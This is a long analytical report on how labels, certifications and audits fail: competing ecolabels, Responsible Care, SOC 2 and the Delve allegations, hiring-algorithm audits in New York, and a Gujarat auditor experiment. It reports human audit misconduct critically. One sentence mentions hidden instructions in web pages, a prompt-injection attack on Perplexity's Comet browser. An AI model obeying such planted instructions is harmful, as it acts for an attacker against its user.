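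| NGO only | 9 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Industry only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

When the industry adds its own label, nearly half of the firms with the NGO label switch to the easier one. Many other firms that had done nothing now make a small improvement, and in this example their gain exactly offsets the loss from the firms that switched. The industry also sets a lower standard than it would if its label were the only one, because the firms that can improve most cheaply have already chosen the NGO's.

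In other examples, the second label does harm. Harm is most likely when firms have similar costs, since the two labels then compete for the same firms, or when most firms can improve cheaply and the NGO label would have reached nearly all of them. The second label helps when only a few firms can improve cheaply, because the NGO can keep a strict standard for them while the industry label attracts some of the rest. Fischer and Lyon suggest that competition may therefore be useful in the early years of a market and harmful later.

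Competition among NGOs can have a similar effect. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* finds that a fixed number of NGOs compete by raising their standards, but that new entrants push standards down.

AI assurance is probably still at the early stage that Fischer and Lyon describe, so an easy badge could be worthwhile if it brought in vendors that would otherwise do nothing. But the easy label they describe requires a real improvement. A pledge that companies can join by filling in a form may draw some applicants away from the stricter schemes without making any product safer.

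### When buyers do not know the standard

Fischer and Lyon assume that labels are always accurate and that buyers understand them perfectly. Harbaugh and colleagues drop the second assumption. A buyer who sees an unfamiliar label has to judge whether the product is good or the label is easy to get.

Suppose a label is equally likely to be strict, so that only good products pass, or so easy that every product passes. Buyers think half of one manufacturer's products are good, but only a tenth of another's. Seeing the label raises their estimate of the chance that a product is good from 50% to 67% for the first manufacturer, but only from 10% to 18% for the second. When the label is on the second manufacturer's product, they conclude that the label is probably easy. If they knew the label was strict, they would be certain that a labelled product from either manufacturer was good.

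A label is least persuasive for a seller with a bad reputation, even though such a seller has the most to gain from one if its product is good. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join a club that would have him as a member. An unknown AI company with an unfamiliar "responsible AI" seal is in much the same position as that seller.

More labels make the problem worse. In one of their cases, a product's quality and a label's standard are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If there is one label and every product that qualifies has it, buyers can expect a labelled product's quality to be about 67, compared with 50 for all products. With two labels that buyers cannot tell apart, the figure falls to 62.5, and with ten it falls to 54. A label then proves only that a product met the easiest of the standards, which is likely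 to be very low if there are many.

The confusion also affects which labels sellers choose. Disreputable firms have a reason to adopt the labels that reputable firms use, much as Edelman suggested that dubious websites exploited TRUSTe's early members. Reputable firms then have a reason to drop those labels.

Buyers had many ecolabels to tell apart. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a directory of 363, of which NGOs ran 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit companies 42. They note that the FSC and SFI labels look similar. Their model fits shoppers better than professional buyers, who have good reason to find out what a standard requires.

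The European Commission found similar problems in the EU. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the EEB, a network of environmental groups, repeats the Commission's figures. More than half of green claims on products were vague, misleading or unfounded, and almost half of the 230 available ecolabels had very weak verification or none. The second figure counts labels rather than products, so it does not measure how often shoppers see a weak label.

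### Responsible Care before and after outside audits

Researchers studied the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme both with and without outside audits, which makes it a good test of whether audits can make a weak scheme work. The industry's trade association started the programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

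In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that emitted more than expected were more likely to belong to the industry's self-regulation program, a case of adverse selection. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, since they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

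After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately and so looked dirtier at the start. King and Lenox therefore put more weight on the finding of no benefit than on the apparent harm. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully announce large improvements even if it was falling behind its competitors.

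They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that another researcher credited with making American nuclear plants safer. The institute was backed by a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so sanctions may not explain all of the difference.

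Responsible Care later introduced outside checks. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that certification by accredited auditors became mandatory from 2005, with members' first audits due by the end of 2007. The auditors visited both headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

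The audits had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. In the final version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities. Neither result rules out a small benefit or one that took more than a few years to appear.

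One likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, not how much it emitted. The programme modelled its certification on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI, so these findings are a reason not to assume that certified developers have safer models.

The evidence on ISO 14001 is more encouraging. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues considered the most systematic found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones, although another found no link between certification and lower emissions. Auditing management systems may therefore help in some settings, but the evidence from Responsible Care suggests that adding audits to an existing scheme is not enough.

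### The EU's rule for sustainability labels

In response to weak ecolabels, the EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) bans companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless the label is based on a certification scheme or comes from a public authority. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, reports that the directive took effect on 27 September 2026. The directive also restricts general claims such as "eco-friendly" that a company cannot support with recognised environmental performance.

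A company cannot avoid the ban by calling its own questionnaire a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, admit any company that meets them, and have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label. The party that monitors compliance must be independent of both the company and the scheme's owner. According to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, a label from a public authority outside the EU must also meet the requirements for certification schemes. These conditions would exclude a label run the way Energy Star was when GAO examined it, when most manufacturers vouched for their own figures. They would not necessarily exclude a scheme like Responsible Care after 2005, because an independent auditor can satisfy the rule by checking management procedures.

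A second proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have specific environmental claims verified before using them. C2C Certified (2026), which runs a product certification programme, describes the proposal as withdrawn. A company that can no longer use an unverified label can therefore still make a specific claim in words without having it verified first, though the general law on misleading advertising applies.

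No comparable EU rule covers AI badges as a group. The AI Act regulates the CE mark but not logos that vendors design themselves. The sustainability directive might apply to a few AI badges, because it covers voluntary marks that promote a product or business for its social or environmental characteristics. The social characteristics include equal treatment, so the ban could arguably cover a "fair AI" seal, though it probably would not cover a badge for security or accuracy. The directive also protects only consumers, and many AI badges are aimed at corporate buyers.

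If the EU extended the same test to AI, many current badges would have to change or disappear. The Cloud Security Alliance's pledge and STAR Level 1 self-assessment would fail because no outside party monitors them. TrustArc's seal would have difficulty passing because TrustArc both owns the seal and does the assessment. STAR Level 2, which uses a separate assessor, would come closer to passing.

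## SOC 2 reports and the pressure to issue them quickly

A SOC 2 report already involves a separate assessor, which the EU now requires for sustainability labels. Only an accounting firm can issue one, and the firm must be independent of the company it examines, even though that company chooses and pays it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules. In 2026 the AICPA warned that some firms were issuing the reports too quickly, and an anonymous writer accused a software start-up of mass-producing them.

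### How the examination works

Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot to banks. Its managers first describe the system, including the software, the staff who run it, the data it handles and the outside suppliers it depends on. The examination does not cover any product they leave out of this description.

They also choose which of five "trust services categories" the report will cover. Security, the standard one, covers protection against unauthorised access. Availability covers whether the system is running when customers need it, and processing integrity covers whether it handles data completely, accurately and on time. Confidentiality covers any information the company has promised to protect, and privacy covers personal information.

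The criteria for each category are general. For example, the security criteria require a company to control who can get into its systems, but the company decides how. The chatbot company might cut off departing employees' access within a day, while a competitor allows a week. The accountant judges whether such measures, called controls, are good enough to meet the criteria. Two companies with equally favourable reports can therefore have quite different security practices.

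The managers then sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria, and the accountant tests it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For the chatbot company's rule on departing employees, the accountant would read the rule and check that somebody is responsible for it. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. The accountant would pick a sample of the employees who left during that time and compare the date each person left with the date they lost access.

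If the company is late removing access for 10% of departing employees, a random sample of 25 will miss the problem about 7% of the time, and a sample of five will miss it about 59% of the time. A single forgotten account can be enough for an attacker, but if the company is late with only 1% of departing employees, even a sample of 25 will miss the problem about 78% of the time.

If the accountant finds a late removal, the report lists it as an exception beside the test, and the managers can add an explanation. The accountant then gives an overall opinion, which is unqualified if the controls met the criteria in all material respects, qualified if they did so except for a specific problem, and adverse if the problems are serious and widespread. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. An unqualified report can still contain exceptions, for instance if a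 second control limited the damage.

### What the logo omits

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, although many vendors describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant". The examination has no pass mark, and a company that receives an adverse opinion has still been through it. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, points out that accountants never use the term "compliance" in these examinations.

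A SOC 2 logo on a website does not show whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, which categories and products it covers, when the period ended, what problems the auditor found or whether the opinion was favourable. Most visitors cannot look these things up, because accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system to understand them. A company can commission a shorter public version, SOC 3, which contains the opinion but not the detailed tests.

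The AICPA wrote the SOC 2 criteria for data systems in general, and like ISO/IEC 42001, they set no limit on a chatbot's errors, bias or dangerous answers. The processing integrity criteria come closest because they concern accuracy, but accuracy is harder to define for a chatbot than for a payroll system, and the company writes the definition. The company may list a control against hidden instructions in web pages, the kind of attack that worked on Perplexity's Comet browser, but the criteria do not name that attack.

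SOC 2 does cover some of AI customers' worries. If the chatbot company promises not to train on the banks' data, an accountant examining confidentiality can test the controls behind that promise. The examination may not cover the developer of the underlying model, though, because companies can exclude a supplier's controls. The accountant then tests only how the company supervises that supplier.

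### Software vendors and quick reports

The AICPA introduced SOC reports in 2011. For a company with hundreds of customers, one report can replace hundreds of separate inspections, and corporate buyers have come to expect it. Underhill (2026), in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*, says buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 to evaluate a vendor's security. A start-up may therefore need the report before it can make its first big sale. Scytale, which sells compliance software, used the fear of losing such a sale in its advertising. According to Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, the company put up billboards during New York's tech week with the message that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 "and you don't have it".

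Dozens of companies now sell such software. It connects to a client's systems and collects evidence automatically, which saves staff from taking screenshots and gives accountants a better view of the controls. Accountants quoted by the Journal of Accountancy welcome this automation but object to vendors that promise a result in weeks or even hours. A Type 2 report on a six-month period cannot be ready before the six months are over, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor means a Type 1 report or a Type 2 report covering a very short period.

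Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign the reports. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with operations overseas, to which they refer customers. Their advertising sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, complains that vendors are trying to dictate how accountants do the examination without understanding the profession's standards.

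The accountants who make these complaints mostly work for established firms, which lose business to cheaper competitors. But Terry O'Brien of Schellman, an audit firm, made one claim that is easy to check. He said that any five reports from some of these competitors would be identical except for the client's logo. Security staff also have doubts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk*, reports a survey in which they blamed fast programmes for making businesses less resilient. The 87% figure measures opinion, not the number of breaches.

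Referrals can also put pressure on honest accountants. Suppose a small firm gets 80 of its 100 SOC 2 clients from one vendor. If the firm issues several qualified opinions, or takes two months longer than the vendor promised, the vendor can send the next clients elsewhere. Even without a bribe, the firm knows that a strict examination could cost it most of its income.

The AICPA dealt with this problem in April 2026. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes several arrangements that may threaten an accountant's independence or objectivity:

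- the accountant gets a large share of its clients from one vendor, or works with that vendor exclusively;
- the vendor sets the deadline, regardless of how much evidence the accountant needs;
- the vendor sells the software and the examination as a package and sets the accountant's fee;
- the vendor has a right to observe the accountant's work or sit in on talks with the client.

Some contracts go further and may forbid the accountant to disparage the vendor, which could prevent the accountant from telling a client that the software is at fault. Others may make the accountant pay the vendor for access to the evidence. The article also warns that accountants may be responsible for a vendor's advertising if it promises a "100% pass rate". Buyers should dislike that promise too, since they learn little from a favourable report that every applicant gets.

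An accountant who sees a serious threat must apply safeguards or refuse the work. The weak point is that the accountant is the first to judge whether a threat is serious, and the accountants who depend most on a vendor have the most to lose by refusing.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer published an attack on Delve, a compliance-software start-up. Two MIT dropouts had founded the company in 2023, and according to Inc., it raised $32 million in 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. Delve promised to make companies compliant in days. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company did this by writing the auditors' conclusions for them, which the company denies.

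The main evidence is a spreadsheet that Delve left publicly accessible, with links to draft reports for hundreds of clients. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts and found the same sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of them. It appeared in the section where each company is supposed to describe its own system. This suggests that clients wrote little of their own descriptions, but it does not prove fraud, since start-ups often use similar cloud services and adopt standard policies.

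The auditor's sections are more troubling. DeepDelver found drafts that already contained test procedures, results and a favourable conclusion, although the client had not yet supplied a description, a network diagram or a signature. One draft, apparently created to try out the software, was for a company called "g" and included an auditor's report.

The results were also implausibly uniform. Of the 494 drafts, 259 were for Type 2 reports. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the company had no security incidents, no significant changes to staff or their roles and no departing customers during the period, so the auditor could not test the related controls. If each company had just a 10% chance of a significant staff change in those months, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about one in 700 billion. The drafts must therefore have contained text that nobody had adapted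 to the client, though it could in principle have been a placeholder for an auditor to replace later.

DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both belonged to one operation run from India with little real presence in the United States. One of Gradient's directors allegedly offered DeepDelver both audits for less than $2,000 in total. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a business blog.

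Several of the clients that DeepDelver names are AI companies, including Lovable, Bland, Browser Use and Cluely. A different firm, Prescient Assurance, examined Lovable, and DeepDelver concedes that Prescient's tests and conclusions appear to be specific to the company. It objects instead that the report's description, which it traces to Delve's template, mentions security measures that Prescient did not test. Even a conscientious auditor can therefore put its name on a report that contains doubtful statements.

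### What Delve replied

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not issue reports, because independent auditors test the controls and sign the opinion. It says that reports resemble one another because many companies adopt the same set of controls. It also says that the ready-made board minutes and policies that DeepDelver called fake evidence are only templates, which customers must correct before they use them.

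The second point could explain much of the shared wording in the descriptions, but not identical test results. The first depends on what auditors did with the drafts. Delve says it gives customers a draft report to edit, and that auditors test the controls afterwards. If the auditors then did real tests and rewrote the results, the drafts would be sloppy but fairly harmless. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of one company, Ziina, and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver claims the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet, but readers of the blog post have to trust that wider claim unless they compare the files themselves.

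Delve later became more conciliatory. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He added that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and had stopped any automation that interacted with audits. He also accused DeepDelver of buying Delve's product under false pretences to steal data for a smear campaign. That might be true, and if so, DeepDelver may have chosen the most damaging examples. But Kaushik describes the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so the two sides agree that the drafts existed and disagree about what they mean.

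Delve also offered customers a free second audit by an "AICPA-accredited" auditor. The AICPA does not accredit auditors for SOC 2, and its April article gives the similar phrase "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), one of the founders described this as merely "parting ways".

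### Lawsuits and breaches

Delve's legal trouble began with an attack on one of its customers. In March 2026 hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a security breach that Fortune (2026) linked to the attack. Contractors whose personal data Mercor held then sued.

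Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) counts five lawsuits in the first week of April. One of them names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM alongside Mercor. At least one of the others is against Mercor alone, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Captain Compliance advertises one of Delve's competitors and treats the allegations as proven, so its list of lawsuits is more useful than its opinion of them. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Delve's conduct, and no regulator appears to have announced charges.

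TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Context AI and Lovable, two other AI companies that had used Delve, also had security problems that spring. Attackers got into the web-hosting company Vercel through an app made by Context AI, and Lovable accidentally exposed customers' chats. Context AI has since hired another software vendor and another auditor.

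These incidents are weak evidence that Delve's reports were false. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, so three with publicised incidents would be less than 0.2% of the total, and journalists were looking specifically for Delve customers. Lovable had left Delve in late 2025 and attributed its incident to a configuration error. LiteLLM's attackers used login details stolen through another compromised program, and a properly examined company might not have prevented that attack either.

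There is little evidence on whether SOC 2 reports predict fewer breaches. The reports are confidential, so researchers cannot easily collect them and compare favourable reports with unfavourable ones. Comparing companies with and without a report could also mislead. Companies usually get a report because they sell to large customers, and such companies hold more data worth stealing, so they could suffer more breaches even if the examination had made them safer. A better test would compare insurance claims, as the UK did for Cyber Essentials, among companies of similar size that hold similar data. It would also have to separate Type 1 from Type 2 reports and strict accounting firms from lenient ones.

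### Who checks the accountants

State boards of accountancy license accountants in the United States and can discipline them. But a board usually needs a complaint before it acts, and a buyer may never realise that a report is poor. The more regular check is peer review, in which an accountant from outside the firm examines a selection of its work, normally every three years.

The reviewer classifies a selected engagement as "nonconforming" if it did not follow professional standards in all material respects. For SOC 2, one warning sign is a set of reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, because clients with different systems face different risks. Nonconforming work makes a firm more likely to receive a deficiency in its review. The firm may then have to change how it manages quality or let an outsider review completed engagements.

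A reviewer who looks at only one SOC 2 file cannot see whether it matches the firm's others. The AICPA addressed this in May 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers should first ask how a firm uses compliance software and whether its timetables are reasonable. If they see a heightened risk, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early.

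Comparing five reports takes little work and is very likely to expose a firm that copies nearly everything. If 90% of its reports came from one template, a random selection of five would almost certainly include at least two copies. If 30% did, the chance of selecting at least two would be 47%. A reviewer who selected only one report would have no copies to compare, however much the firm copied. A firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could still issue 3,000 in the three years between reviews, and buyers would rely on many of them before anyone compared them.

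The comparison can also miss some bad reports. If a client gave its accountant minutes of a board meeting that never happened, and the minutes looked specific to that client, the report would too. To catch this, a reviewer would have to ask what the accountant did to confirm that the meeting took place.

For some reviews, the AICPA has an expert repeat part of the reviewer's work. It says this programme, which dates from the mid-2010s, has improved the performance of both firms and reviewers. But the May article does not include failure rates or the number of SOC 2 engagements that reviewers found nonconforming, so outsiders cannot tell whether poor reports are limited to a few firms or common across the market. The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of their own.

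### What a careful reader can learn from a full report

A corporate buyer can usually get the full report under a confidentiality agreement. It may be a hundred pages or longer, but a few parts contain most of what the buyer needs.

| Part of the report | What to check | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant's opinion | Whether it is unqualified, and who signed it | The firm has no verifiable licence or peer-review record |
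| Type and dates | How long the period was and when it ended | Type 1 only, or a period that ended more than a year ago |
| System description | Whether it includes the product on offer and the AI model behind it | General text that would fit any software company |
| Categories | Whether the tests cover every category the managers mention | The managers claim privacy, but all the tests concern security |
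| Tests and results | What the accountant inspected, and how many items | The accountant mostly asked staff and accepted their answers |
| Exceptions | What failed, and how the managers responded | The same failure appears two years in a row |
| Customers' duties | What the buyer must do for the controls to work | The buyer has not switched on a required setting |

Readers can spot some of these problems without technical knowledge. DeepDelver cites a leaked draft in which the managers claimed that the auditor had covered all five categories, although the only tests concerned security. A reader could find the mismatch by comparing two sections of the document.

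A few minor exceptions should not deter a buyer. They show that the accountant looked closely enough to find something, and the managers' response shows how the company handles a mistake. A report without exceptions may mean that the company was careful or that the accountant was careless. The sample sizes and test descriptions help a buyer judge which is more likely. For example, an accountant who inspected the records of 25 departing employees had a real chance of finding one whose access was removed late.

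A large buyer, such as a bank with 200 software suppliers, probably has several reports from the same accounting firm on file. It can compare five of them, as the AICPA's reviewers do, without waiting for the firm's next peer review.

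## Who chooses and pays the assessor

SOC 2 accountants are paid by the companies they examine, and some also depend on a software vendor to send them clients. Many assessors of AI products are in a similar position. The effects are easy to see in hiring software, because vendors have publicised audits of it and New York City requires them. The strongest evidence that how assessors are paid changes what they report comes from factories in India.

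### Two vendors that commissioned audits

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In 2019 AI researchers called its analysis of applicants' faces "digital snake oil". HireVue later sought outside evaluations partly to build trust, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). The evaluators it hired included ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

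ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes an audit of one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software scores applicants on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and ranks them. The top group is interviewed, the bottom group is rejected, and a person reviews the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales.

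ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff and outsiders, including groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It then ranked their concerns, reviewed HireVue's documents and listed planned fixes. The process revealed at least one problem. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority applicants had more often given very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue closed the gap by letting the algorithm score short answers too. However, ORCAA took HireVue's word that it had made the fixes. It also accepted HireVue's assurances on data security, which were based on a SOC 2 report and other badges, because security was outside ORCAA's expertise.

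HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release that quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias, and called the audited case "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business and that the audit was not comprehensive. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), HireVue defended its wording by saying that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates take. That may be true, but the press release left out ORCAA's differing view. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that sells bias monitoring, complained that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing. ORCAA's report was candid even though HireVue paid for it, but a vendor can still mislead buyers about what a candid report found.

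pymetrics, which screened applicants with simple games, went to researchers at Northeastern University instead. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describe the company's claim that it tests each model against the four-fifths rule and retrains the model until it passes. Under this rule of thumb, US regulators generally see evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8 and the tool just passes. If it selects 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7 and it fails.

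According to their page *Algorithm Audits*, the researchers mainly asked whether the company's source code applied the four-fifths rule as its documentation described. They could answer that by examining the code, which is stronger evidence than interviews. But the question was narrow, and the newsletter article *Who Audits the Auditors* reports that they found the software largely free of social biases but did not address whether it identified the best applicants. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would also tend to pass the four-fifths rule.

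pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the eight authors of the academic paper about it, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, worked for the company. University researchers have other income and need repeat business less than a consultancy does. Even so, they were checking the vendor's own claim against criteria the vendor had adopted. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring tools, and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability without common standards and a regulator to enforce them.

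### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, or gives them a score above the median. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio between groups' rates, so a tool can fail the four-fifths rule and still be legal under Local Law 144.

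The rules bar the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also has considerable freedom because, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for published audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

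These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use automated tools, or it may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit, and each decides for itself whether it does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Other employers may have been unaware of the law, still been looking for an auditor, or posted the audit where nobody could find it.

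Compliance was perfect if only 18 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but about 9% if half of the 391 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. The published results are consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule.

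Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits by 11 auditors for *Auditing the Audits* and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but they published their data and code.

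Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit like that can satisfy an employer's lawyers without revealing anything about the tool.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 50 people of unknown sex, all of them women, it selected 45 of 150 women and the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions of this kind. Under the milder assumption that people with missing data resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

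One auditor declared in its reports whether a tool had "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. The firm may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may have kept the results to themselves. Readers cannot tell which, and in either case it is hard to estimate how strongly a published pass indicates that a tool meets the standard.

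### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

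The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so they left out employers that had commissioned an audit and hidden it.

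The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though DLA Piper's account of the main findings matches Timko and Schmidt's.

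### The experiment in Gujarat

Better enforcement would still leave employers free to choose their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the audited company loses that choice. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit an annual audit.

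Under the ordinary system, each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

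The sample was 473 plants, of which the researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

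The researchers also had the colleges take readings at plants under the old system to check the ordinary auditors' work. The auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Real pollution does not cluster like that, so the auditors must have made up many of their figures.

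Across all pollutants, the colleges found that 56% of readings complied with the limits, while the ordinary auditors reported about 85%. The reform reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about five, cutting false reports of compliance by roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants where the reform applied, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

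Plants in the reformed system also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The size of the average reduction is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

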